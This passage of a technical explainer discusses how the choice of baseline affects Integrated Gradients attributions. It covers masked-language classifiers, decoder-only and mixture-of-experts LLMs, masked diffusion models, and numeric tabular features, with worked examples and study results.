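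Madsen and colleagues masked words in half of the texts in each training batch, at rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, and left the other half intact. RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked texts didn't fall overall across 16 datasets. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial question-answering tasks.

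A fully masked text contains no information except its length, so a sensible classifier's accuracy on such texts should be at least as high as that of always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while those trained on masked texts matched that accuracy. IG uses the fully masked text as its [MASK] baseline, so training on masked texts should also make the model's output for that baseline more sensible.

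Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained on masks passed this statistical test consistently. Passing shows only that the test found nothing unusual about an input, which doesn't prove that the input is familiar to the model.

With these models, they masked the highest-scored words in stages, recomputed the scores after each stage, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words. The area between the two accuracy curves measures faithfulness, and higher is better. On SST2, IG with signed scores reached 31.8%, IG with absolute scores 13.7%, and gradient length 12.2%. Gradient length, which worked well for finding planted tokens in BERT, does poorly here, probably because it doesn't distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose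 it.

Masking one word at a time scored 51.6% on SST2, well above IG, but the test also inserts [MASK], which gives this method an advantage. On one of the artificial question-answering tasks, the two were practically equal, at 40.2% and 40.3%. IG used only a zero baseline with 20 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether [MASK] is the better baseline in a model that can read masks. The remedy also requires a specially trained model, so it doesn't help explain a classifier already in use.

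### Deletion, masking, null attention and random replacement

For an existing model, the experimenter has to choose among imperfect ways of removing a word.

| Operation | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | Later words change position |
| Masking | A special token in place of the word | The token may be unfamiliar after fine-tuning |
| Null attention | A text in which the network ignores the word | Gaps in the middle of a text are unusual |
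| Random replacement | A different word from the vocabulary | The new word has a meaning of its own |

Planted tokens make it possible to compare some of these operations, because LIME depends on removing words and the correct answer is known. For BERT, with 3,000 altered copies of each text, LIME's precision averaged 0.83 when words were replaced with [UNK], 0.78 with [MASK] and 0.76 when they were deleted. Bastings and colleagues suggest that [UNK] did best because BERT's fine-tuning included it but not [MASK]. This fits the argument that familiarity matters, but on IMDB deletion was slightly better than [UNK] under all three rules, perhaps because losing words affects a long review less.

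*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, null attention and [MASK]. Averaging reduces the influence of any one operation but hides cases where the operations give different results.

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, compared two ways of removing words, null attention and random replacement, on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They kept the highest-scored words of short sentences, removed the others, and measured how much the probability of the predicted next word fell. The results were similar for Mistral 7B, but explanations for GPT-2 looked slightly less faithful with random replacement. For both models, the attribution methods ranked in the same order either way.

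Amara and colleagues think random words disturb the context of the words that remain. Another possible reason is that they also used null attention to compute the explanations, so the test matched the way they produced the scores. The stable order is reassuring for comparisons between very different methods. But IG wasn't among those methods, and changing its baseline may make less difference than changing the operation.

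## Generative language models with and without a mask token

The classifiers in the previous sections made one prediction per text. A generative model such as GPT-2 or Llama makes a separate prediction for each new token, based on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Most of these models are decoder-only, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and they are trained to predict the next token. This training doesn't replace any words with a mask token, so the vocabulary usually has no [MASK] token to use as a baseline.

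### Attributing the next token

To explain a generated token y, the user treats the logit of y as the model's output and calculates a score for each token before y, as with a classifier. The scores sum to the logit of y after the actual text minus its logit after the baseline text.

The tokens that the model has already generated complicate this because they are both outputs and inputs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." When the model predicts "noir", its input includes "Le chien est". If all the tokens move along the path, these three words get a large share of the attribution because they make a French adjective likely.

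A user who wants to know which part of the prompt led to "noir" should hold the words generated before it fixed by using their real embeddings as their baseline vectors. Those words then score zero, and the prompt tokens share only what the prompt adds to the answer so far. The word "French" in the instruction may therefore score low for "noir", since "Le chien est" already establishes the language.

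Nguyen measured the effect of this choice on OLMoE, whose unseen tokens have near-zero embeddings. The experiment used a zero baseline and 120 factual questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. When all tokens moved, the generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens of the chat template, especially the start-of-text token. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means identical, and their top-five lists overlapped by only 56% on average.

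These figures matter to a developer who finds an invented fact in a summary. The scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one, so the source document may have contributed to the error even if most of the attribution falls on the summary's own earlier words. To find out which passage contributed, the developer has to hold the summary fixed and attribute to the document alone.

For an answer of several tokens, the usual output is the log-probability of the whole answer:

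log p(y₁ … y_T | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Because IG is linear, a prompt token's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens, as long as the answer is fixed and every score uses the same baseline. A removal test should alter the prompt and recompute the probability of the original answer. Letting the model generate a new answer would not test these scores.

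The logit and the log-probability also give different scores. Suppose a word in the prompt raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary by 3. IG on the logit gives that word a score of 3, but the probabilities don't change, so IG on the log-probability gives it 0. In the OLMoE experiment, the two rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.57. The log-probability is probably the better choice for most readers, who want to know why the model chose one token over the others.

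### Zero, padding, end-of-text and neutral prompts

For models without a mask token, the most common baseline is a zero vector at every position. The original argument for zero embeddings was weak even for the networks of 2017, and decoder-only models can also have very large gradients near zero, as described below.

Many decoder-only models have padding tokens, but next-token training normally ignores them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises the same objection to padding tokens as to zero embeddings.

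The end-of-text token is properly trained, since it marks the boundary between documents. It therefore also signals that a new document is about to begin and the earlier text no longer matters. A row of these tokens would represent a series of empty documents. The token can also act as an attention sink, a position that attention heads weight heavily whatever it contains. For this reason, *Jacobian Scopes* avoids start and end tokens as fillers in a removal test. However, the Qwen models use the same token for padding and end of text, so the test couldn't fully avoid end tokens on those models.

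The remaining option is a neutral prompt, which keeps the chat template and the instruction and replaces only the content, which must keep the same number of tokens. For the translation example, the baseline could replace "The dog is black." with "The thing is there." Both endpoints are then realistic texts. The template tokens are the same in both, so they score 0, which is useful when they would otherwise receive a third of the attribution.

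A neutral prompt also changes what the scores mean. With "The dog is white." as the baseline, only "black" can receive attribution, and its score is the difference in the logit of "noir" between the prompt with "black" and the prompt with "white". This comparison is clear and often what a user wants, but it no longer measures the word's effect relative to no information.

### Token number 0

Attribution software may choose a baseline without the user noticing. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, uses a baseline of zeros unless the user supplies one. If the program passes embeddings to Captum, the baseline consists of zero vectors. If it passes token IDs and attributes at the embedding layer, the baseline is the embedding of token 0, repeated at every position.

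In BERT, token number 0 is [PAD], so using it as the default baseline is at least conventional. In GPT-2, token number 0 is the exclamation mark, so a user who keeps the default compares "The capital of France is" with "!!!!!". Any real exclamation mark in the prompt scores exactly 0 because it matches the baseline. GPT-2 also probably continues a row of exclamation marks with another one, so its output at this baseline is far from neutral when the token to be explained is "!".

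This mistake is easy to miss because the scores still satisfy completeness. A user can catch it by converting the baseline's token numbers back to text before running IG.

### Large gradients near the zero baseline

*Jacobian Scopes* examines the path from a zero baseline in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024. In the example, the model predicts "liberal" as a description of a person, and the plain gradient identifies "Columbia" as the most influential word in the prompt. IG with 20 steps instead assigns large scores to the first few tokens, which makes "Columbia" hard to spot.

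The paper plots the length of each token's gradient at several points on the path. At α ≈ 0.01, where the input is almost all zeros, the gradients are large and fall almost entirely on the first tokens, dropping off roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients. Close to α = 1, the pattern matches the plain gradient. The paper attributes the pattern near α = 0 to the network's attention sinks, which determine the result because near-zero inputs are far out-of-distribution. IG averages gradients over the path, and the gradients near α = 0 are so large that they outweigh those from more realistic inputs.

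The evidence for this explanation is one sentence, but the size of the gradients has a plausible mechanical cause. Llama, Qwen and Gemma rescale each token's vector to a standard size before every layer's main computations. If an embedding is 100 times smaller, the same change to it shifts its direction 100 times as much, so the gradient grows as 1/α until a small constant in the rescaling formula limits it. If the gradients followed 1/α exactly, the five points nearest zero in a 20-step sum would make up 63% of the total.

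Some of this may not matter if the user sums each token's coordinates with their signs. Suppose a model divides a two-number embedding by its norm and outputs the first number of the result. The output is 0.6 for both the embedding (3, 4) and the same embedding shrunk to 1% of its size, (0.03, 0.04). At the smaller embedding, the gradient is (12.8, −9.6), and multiplying it by the original embedding (3, 4) coordinate by coordinate gives 38.4 and −38.4. Their signed sum is 0, which is correct because the output hasn't changed, but their norm is about 54.

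*Jacobian Scopes* ranks tokens by the norm, so large gradients that would cancel in a signed sum count in full. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also pass the unscaled vector on to later layers. But ranking by the norm means that the paper's results apply only to the version of IG with the weaker justification.

The paper also reports a removal test on six models from 2024 and 2025 with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The test replaces the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combines the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct token. A more negative result is better. On LAMBADA, the models predict the last word of a story passage, and on IWSLT, the last word of an English translation from German. Each result comes from 1,000 passages.

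| Model | LAMBADA, IG | LAMBADA, gradient × input | IWSLT, IG | IWSLT, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

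IG does clearly worse than gradient multiplied by input in six of the twelve settings, about equally well in five, and better in one. On the two Qwen models the methods are practically tied, so integrating along the path seems to have added computing time there without improving the results.

The differences between IG and gradient multiplied by input on Gemma all depend on the filler. When the test inserted padding embeddings instead of zeros, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other in all four Gemma settings, so IG's worst losses and its only win disappeared. IG was still behind on both Llama models. For the 3B model on LAMBADA, IG scored −0.77 and gradient multiplied by input scored −1.32. *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs", but the results support this only for Llama, and only for IG with norms.

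### A positive result with five steps

A study of larger models from 2024 came to a more favourable view of IG. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use attributions to steer a model, that is, to change its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it generates text. They first find the three tokens that most favour a preferred answer over a rejected one, and the three that most favour the rejected answer. The output they attribute is

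f(x) = log p(preferred answer | x) − log p(rejected answer | x)

They replace these tokens with the baseline, which can be a zero or masked embedding, and build the steering vector from the resulting changes in activations.

For Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised accuracy by 13.22% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores there also shifted the model towards the truthful answer, and removing those with the most positive scores had the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues describe IG as more stable and reliable than plain gradients and report that a comparison with other attribution methods supported their choice of IG.

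Several differences could explain why IG looks better here. The scores are signed sums, so large gradients that cancel don't affect them. The output is the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, so anything that affects both equally drops out. If the first token raises both log-probabilities by 5, its score is 0, which should remove much of the attention-sink effect. IG also used only five steps for the text models. If the steps are evenly spaced and end at the input, the lowest one is at α = 0.2, so the sum skips the region around 0.01 where the gradients in Llama 3.2 were most distorted. Such a coarse sum may be far from satisfying completeness, but steering needs only the right tokens at the top and bottom of the ranking.

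The steering results are also indirect evidence about attribution. A steering vector can work well even if some of the six tokens are wrong, because the method combines changes from 50 examples. The experiments show that IG is useful for steering with these settings, but they don't rule out the distortion seen in the path analysis.

### Expert routing along the path

Completeness can fail for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small sub-networks called experts, and a router scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. As the embeddings move along IG's path, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so IG's attributions leave them out. The proof of completeness doesn't cover these models because it assumes a continuous function.

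A small example has one input, x, and two experts. Expert A outputs x, expert B outputs 2 + 3x, and the router uses A for x up to 0.5 and B above it. Between the baseline of 0 and the input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 5. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 3 on the second, so IG gives x a score of 2. The score is 3 less than the change in output because IG misses the jump from 0.5 to 3.5 at the switch, however many steps it uses.

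The user can also record which experts the router chose for the real input and use them along the whole path. In the example, expert B then handles every point. Its output rises from 2 to 5 and IG gives x a score of 3, so completeness holds. But the output at the baseline is now 2, which the real model doesn't give for an input of 0. IG is therefore attributing the prediction of a different model, whose choice of experts doesn't depend on the input. Neither version's score for x includes the effect of switching to expert B.

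Nguyen compared both versions on OLMoE with 60 questions. The table shows the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the total that completeness requires, as a percentage of that total.

| Steps | Experts chosen anew at each point | Experts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200 steps. When the experts were chosen anew, the gap didn't shrink steadily with more steps, rising from 56% at 20 steps to more than twice that at 50. Short trials on Mixtral 8x7B and an early Qwen mixture-of-experts model showed a similar pattern. The same code gave almost exact sums on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely.

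The 17% gap that remains with frozen experts needs another explanation. The path starts at zero, so it may pass through the same region of steep gradients as in Llama. The calculation also used a number format with only two to three significant digits, which could add rounding errors.

The ranking can still be informative when the gap is large. OLMoE's attributions beat random rankings for 91% of the explained tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, and they did only slightly worse on tokens with larger gaps. Random rankings are easy to beat, though, so this shows only that the attributions contain some information. Someone who needs the scores as quantities should check the sum before relying on them in such a model.

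Freezing the choice of experts is reasonable when the user wants to know how the tokens affected the prediction, given those experts. If the user wants to know why the model used those experts, the router's scores would be a better output to attribute.

### The mask token in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models start with a row of [MASK] tokens where the answer should be and replace them with words over many steps, in no fixed order. In training, they receive texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked and learn to predict the masked ones. They are therefore trained on masked text, like the fine-tuned classifiers in the previous section.

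*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by Guide Labs in August 2026, describes Steerling-8B, a generative language model with a mask token and 8 billion parameters. The paper argues that the model learns during training to treat [MASK] as "no information at this position". On this view, a baseline of [MASK] embeddings resembles the model's training inputs, and the attribution scores measure how the output changes when the actual text replaces the masks.

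The argument is stronger here than for BERT, because Steerling-8B was also trained on heavily masked text. Its training divides each text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate for each block, uniformly between 0 and 1. Some training inputs therefore had one part almost fully masked and another almost intact, similar to the inputs IG uses when it masks the prompt and keeps the answer.

Even so, training rarely includes a completely masked prompt unless the prompt is short. With a masking rate drawn in this way, all n tokens of a block are masked with probability 1/(n + 1). For a block of 64 tokens, that is 1 in 65. For a prompt that fills three such blocks, it is about 1 in 275,000. Training does include many prompts with nearly every token masked, which probably helps, but it supports the baseline less directly as prompts get longer.

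### Between the mask and the word

The points between [MASK] and a word are blends of the two that never occur in training, although the paper describes the path as running through states the model was trained on.

If a prompt has two tokens, each either masked or present, the trained states form the corners of a square. IG follows the diagonal from the corner where both tokens are masked to the corner where both are present. Training on the corners would be enough only if the model's behaviour there determined its gradients along the diagonal.

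Training a model on masked prompts does not determine its integrated gradients (IG) attributions. Let a and b each be 0 when a token is masked and 1 when it is present, and compare a model that outputs ab with one that outputs a²b. Both models output 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, so training on masked prompts can't distinguish them. Yet IG gives the two tokens ½ and ½ in the first model, and ⅔ and ⅓ in the second. The difference comes entirely from inputs that blend a token with the mask, which never occur in training.

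A familiar endpoint therefore fixes the total that the attributions must add up to, but not how IG divides it. A real network may still behave sensibly between the corners, because networks tend to vary smoothly where training doesn't force them to do otherwise. One could test this by comparing the internal activations for blended prompts with those for randomly masked ones, as Madsen and colleagues did for masked texts.

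Nguyen provides some indirect evidence by running IG on Steerling-8B with a zero baseline rather than [MASK]. The completeness gap for the chat version fell from 27% with 128 steps to 13% with 2,048, with a small rise in between. Because the sum converges so slowly, the output must change sharply somewhere on this path. It might change more smoothly on a path from [MASK], but the experiment didn't test that.

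A user who wants to avoid blends can measure the effect of masking whole tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines input attribution this way, as the drop in the logit when [MASK] replaces one token, but then uses IG to calculate the scores. The drop and the IG score can differ. In both example models, masking either token lowers the output by 1, while the IG scores are smaller. As described earlier, masking one token at a time gives 0 to two words when either is enough. Shapley values calculated over masked prompts would avoid this and also use only trained states. In a masked diffusion model, these methods are better justified than IG, but they need more model runs as the prompt gets longer.

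### Masking the prompt and attributing at each layer

A masked diffusion model produces its answer over many steps, so a user may also want to know at which steps the prompt affected it. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, from October 2026, introduces Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), which calculates separate attributions for each layer and each generation step.

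At step t, the output F_t is the log-probability of the answer tokens that the model has filled in so far. The method runs the model once with the prompt and records the activations a at the chosen layer. It then masks the prompt, keeps the generated tokens, and records the activations a′ at the same layer. The attributions are

DLIG = (a − a′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ [∂F_t / ∂a](a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. This is ordinary IG with activations in place of embeddings, so the scores of all positions add up to F_t with the prompt minus F_t with the prompt masked.

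The paper tests the method on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model adapted from a version of GPT-2. The first task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered "yes" too often, with 91% accuracy when the meanings matched and 36% when they differed. DLIG attribution centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both "yes" and "no" answers, which does not support one possible explanation for the bias, that the two answers relied on prompt information from different layers.

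The second task required chains of facts, such as "Bob is a yerpus" and "Every yerpus is a zumpus". When the model answered correctly, the tokens that favoured the right answer over the wrong one were mostly in the correct chain of facts. Attribution was about as concentrated on that chain for the 69 wrong answers as for the 286 correct ones. The paper concludes that the model located the relevant facts but failed to use them properly. In the third task, the model filled in the missing middle sentence of a story. In the early steps, the amount of attribution on the surrounding sentences was unrelated to the quality of the result, but the two became correlated later. The filled-in sentences were poor overall and shared few words with the originals, so this result is weak evidence about models that do the task well.

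The baseline can still contain some information about the prompt, because attention in DiffuGPT-M runs in both directions and the masked positions can pick up hints about the missing prompt from the generated answer. Differences in attribution between layers also need careful interpretation, because information from the prompt moves to the answer positions as it passes through the network. At the last layer, the model predicts the answer from the activations at those positions, so the prompt tokens can have almost no attribution left. In the paper's examples, some of the decline in prompt attribution at deeper layers therefore comes from how the network works and would appear for any prompt.

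The attributions are also less exact than the paper's completeness test suggests. With 1,000 points on the path, the gap stayed below 0.8% for all 72 combinations of layer and step in one generated text, but the three analyses used only 12 points. The error of such a sum is typically inversely proportional to the number of points, so with 12 it could be about 80 times as large, or more than 60% in the worst combination. The paper describes the 12-point error as within tolerance, but its detailed figures are for 1,000 points, so it is safer to check the sum with the number of points used in the analysis.

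## Zero, mean and sampled baselines for numeric columns

Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for every thousand of yearly income. Incomes in the training data run from 20 to 120 thousand, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. For an applicant who earns 40 thousand, IG multiplies the model's slope by the difference between the applicant's income and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is 0.8 if the model takes raw income, 0.4 if income is min-max scaled to [0, 1], and −0.2 if it is standardized.

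| Form of the column | Income that zero stands for | Slope × distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, in thousands | 0 | 0.02 × 40 | 0.8 |
| Min-max scaled | 20 thousand | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Standardised | 50 thousand | 0.4 × (−0.5) | −0.2 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so the column runs from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The slope adjusts to the scaling, so the raw, min-max and standardised versions of the model give every applicant the same prediction. The scores differ because a baseline of zero represents someone who earns nothing in the raw column, the lowest earner after min-max scaling, and an average earner after standardisation. A bank that has to explain a refusal would list income among the reasons only if it used the standardised version.

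The meaning of a zero baseline therefore depends on how the columns were scaled. In *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026) used IG with a zero vector to find the genes behind a network's cancer predictions. They had standardised all inputs, so zero represented each gene's average activity, and a gene with no activity could still get a large score.

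### Rescaling the baseline with the data

Changing a column's units does not change its attribution score if the analyst converts the baseline too. Suppose a model adds 0.5 for each degree Celsius of body temperature, the patient's temperature is 39 °C and the baseline is 37 °C. The score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In Fahrenheit, the difference from the baseline is 102.2 − 98.6 = 3.6 and the slope is 0.5 / 1.8, so the score is still 1. But an analyst who uses 0 as the baseline in both units gets 19.5 in Celsius and 28.4 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is colder than 0 °C.

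This property is called affine scale invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies it with the same conversion between temperature scales. Suppose T replaces feature xᵢ with cxᵢ + d. The attributions for input T(x), with baseline T(x′) and a model adjusted to match, must equal those for x, with baseline x′ and the original model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) contains a short proof for methods like IG. Multiplying a column by c multiplies the distance from the baseline by c and divides the slope by c, so the two changes cancel. The constant d drops out because it is added to both the input and the baseline.

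Affine scale invariance also helps to single out IG. Critics argued that the symmetry axiom described earlier, which requires equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values, is not enough to single out IG on its own. The 2023 paper proves that, for a suitable class of functions, IG is the only method with a single monotonic path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

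The safest approach is to choose the baseline in the original units and then preprocess it in the same way as the data. "No income" becomes (0 − 50) / 20 = −2.5 in the standardised column, and the score is 0.4 × (−0.5 + 2.5) = 0.8 again. This invariance applies to one model expressed in two units, but a network retrained on rescaled data may learn a different function and therefore give different attributions.

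### When zero is a real amount

Zero is a reasonable baseline for columns where it means "none", such as debts, missed payments or previous loans. It is a poor baseline for age, blood pressure or body temperature, because no living adult has a value near zero and the model has to extrapolate.

A zero baseline gives especially readable scores when the features are amounts that can be summed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists a property called proportionality, which IG satisfies. It says that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. Suppose a model's risk estimate is a nonlinear function of an applicant's total debt, and debts of 10, 30 and 60 thousand together raise the estimate by 0.5 compared with no debt. IG then assigns 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 to the three debts.

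With a mean baseline, the scores are instead proportional to the difference between each debt and its average. If the averages are 20, 20 and 50, the first debt's score has the opposite sign to the other two, although owing money never lowers the risk in this model. This makes sense to someone asking how the applicant differs from others, but it can confuse someone who wants to know what each loan contributed.

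### Values that equal the baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero because its distance from the baseline is zero, as with the fatal blood sugar level in the earlier example. Using the mean as the baseline only changes which value scores zero. If the mean income is 50 thousand, an applicant who earns exactly that gets 0 for income, however steeply the model's output changes with income.

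Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe how an all-zero baseline can hide signs of disease. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. The baseline nearly matches these values, so the attribution disappears in the region that a doctor needs to see. They propose a generated healthy version of the same recording as the baseline, and their tests on three sets of medical images supported it. The closest equivalent for a table of laboratory results is a baseline of normal readings. An abnormally low reading then gets a nonzero score, while a normal reading scores zero, which is probably what the doctor wants.

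An attribution score of zero has a clear meaning only if the baseline does. If the baseline is the mean income, a score of zero for income means that income made no difference to the prediction compared with an average earner, which doesn't imply that income is irrelevant to the model.

### Six baselines for one income

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) classifies baselines by whether every row gets the same baseline and whether a second run reproduces it. The table classifies six common choices this way and shows the score each gives the applicant who earns 40 thousand. For the random baselines, the score is an average over many draws.

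| Baseline | Income used as the reference | Score | Same for every row? | Same on every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | A fixed value, here 0 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | The training mean, 50 | −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum distance | The possible value furthest from 40, which is 120 | −1.6 | No | Yes |
| Uniform | Any value from 20 to 120 with equal chance | −0.6 | No | No |
| Gaussian | 40 plus random noise | 0 | No | No |
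| Training sample | The income of a random training row | −0.2 | If reused | No |

The maximum-distance baseline comes from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value to remove the blind spot. A drawback, which the article points out, is that this baseline contains a lot of information about the input. Haug and colleagues describe a version that uses the actual data row furthest from the row to be explained. Both versions give ordinary values large scores. For example, suppose two standardised columns have equal slopes, a range from −3 to 3, and values of 0.1 and 2. With the mean as the baseline, the second column scores 20 times as much as the first. With the furthest point as the baseline, the distances are 3.1 and 5, so the second column scores only 1.6 times as much.

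The uniform baseline treats all values in a column's range as equally likely, but few columns are distributed that way. Its average income here is 70 thousand, well above the mean, and one billionaire in the data would raise it enormously. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses a narrower uniform baseline, drawn between −1 and 1 for every dataset, to test whether a model has learned to rely less on protected columns such as age. For a standardised column, that range is within one standard deviation of the mean. But a single draw can land close to a person's actual age and make age look unimportant for that person.

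The Gaussian baseline is centred on the input, so positive and negative noise cancel out, and a linear model gives every feature an average score of 0. In a curved model, the average mainly reflects how the slope changes near the input and depends little on how steep it is. A single draw gives each feature its slope times a random number, so ranking features by absolute score is roughly a noisy ranking by gradient.

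### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients averages the IG scores from many training-sample baselines. Written as an integral, its definition is

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

where IGᵢ(x, x′) is the ordinary IG score from baseline x′ and p(x′) is the density of the training data at x′. Each IG score contains an integral of its own, over the position α on the path. With 200 baselines and 50 steps per path, a direct calculation would need 10,000 gradients for each explained row. Erion and colleagues avoid this by sampling both integrals together, as in the formula given earlier. Each draw takes one training row and one position α and needs a single gradient, so 200 draws need 200 gradients, each on a different path. Erion and colleagues designed it for use during training, where they penalise a network for implausible attributions. There, a single draw per example is enough because the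 errors average out over many training steps.

Averaging over sampled baselines can give a feature a nonzero score at its mean when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a model predicts a risk of (s − 5)², where s is a patient's blood sugar, and three training patients have levels of 3, 5 and 7. A new patient has a level of 5, which is also the mean. IG from the mean gives 0. Expected Gradients averages the IG scores from the three training patients, −4, 0 and −4, to get −2.67, which correctly reflects that the new patient's normal level puts their risk below the training average. Completeness still holds, since the score equals the patient's risk of 0 minus the average training risk of 2.67.

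In a linear model, averaging scores over sampled baselines gives the same result as using a mean baseline. The score is the slope times the distance from the mean, so the average earner still gets 0. Xie and Al-Moubayed use this to check their software, because for a linear model IG from the mean, gradient × (input − mean) and Shapley values must all give the same scores.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on two synthetic datasets with 60 columns each. They used 18 measures, each of which removes or keeps the top-scored features and fills the gaps in one of three ways. Expected Gradients did better on 17 of the 18 measures when some columns were strongly correlated, and better or equally well on all 18 when the columns were independent. The margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The columns had a mean of zero and the labels were a linear function of them,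 so if IG started from zero, the two methods should have given nearly the same scores. The reported significance (p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵) also assumes that the 18 measures are independent, although they are all computed from the same attributions. The experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain over a mean baseline, but it doesn't test skewed columns or strongly curved models, where the gain should be larger.

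Sampling adds random error. On the synthetic data, the attributions settled close to the result from all 1,000 background rows after about 100 to 200 rows. Real tables may need more. If one row in 500 has an extreme income, a sample of 200 rows includes such a row only about a third of the time, and the income scores will depend on whether it does.

The user also has to choose which population to draw baselines from. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists try to distinguish from rare ones, gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. A bank could compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those it accepted. Neither group's average prediction is necessarily neutral, and any lean towards acceptance or refusal in that average affects the scores.

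### Haug and colleagues' comparison on five datasets

Haug and colleagues tested these choices on tabular data in 2021, when most comparisons of baselines had used images. Their five datasets were sensor recordings of six physical activities (561 columns), card transactions (30), crime in US communities (100), spam emails (57) and COMPAS records about defendants' risk of reoffending (11). They applied IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, to a neural network. They applied KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of features, to a support vector machine.

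For each method and baseline, the experiment replaced the highest-scored K percent of features with random noise and measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A steep drop in F1 means the attributions picked features the classifier needed.

The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often failed to beat a random baseline. The constant baseline, the Gaussian baseline and the expectation baseline, which is the average of a sample of training rows, did well on average. A blurred baseline, which averages neighbouring columns over 1,000 random column orders, did almost exactly as well as the constant one. No baseline was always best, and on the card transactions they all did equally well.

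Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline follows the data distribution more closely. This fits the failure of the uniform baseline, which had done well in the Distill article's tests on images. Pixels have a fixed range and often fill it, while a column with a few huge values can have a mostly empty range. The suggestion fits the Gaussian baseline less well. Haug and colleagues expect that baseline to resemble the data because many natural quantities are normally distributed, but they centre it on the row being explained, so it resembles values near that row more than the data as a whole.

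The constant baseline of zero did well, but Haug and colleagues had standardised all continuous columns, so zero was the mean of each one. The constant and expectation baselines were therefore nearly the same for those columns, and their similar results are close to measuring the same thing twice. The study supports the mean as a baseline but provides no evidence for zero in raw units. In the integer-coded categorical columns, zero had a different meaning.

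The replacement noise may also have favoured the mean baseline. The paper doesn't specify the noise distribution, but noise for standardised columns is often centred on zero. In a linear model, replacing a value x with such noise changes the output on average by the slope times x, which is the score IG gives with a mean baseline. A maximum-distance baseline gives high scores to ordinary values, but replacing an ordinary value with mild noise changes the output little. Its poor result may therefore come partly from the mismatch between the baseline and the test.

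Haug and colleagues used a network with only one hidden layer because deeper networks tend to compensate for noise in their inputs, which would have hidden the differences between baselines. This makes the test more sensitive, but it leaves open how much those differences matter in the deeper networks that people need to explain. F1 also scores predictions against the true labels, so if the top-scored features had led the network to a wrong prediction, removing them could raise F1 even though the attributions were correct.

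Haug and colleagues describe their study as a basis for further analysis and say its findings may not hold in general. Their evidence makes it reasonable to avoid uniform and maximum-distance baselines for tabular data, but does not establish which of the other baselines is best.

### A 2026 benchmark with known answers

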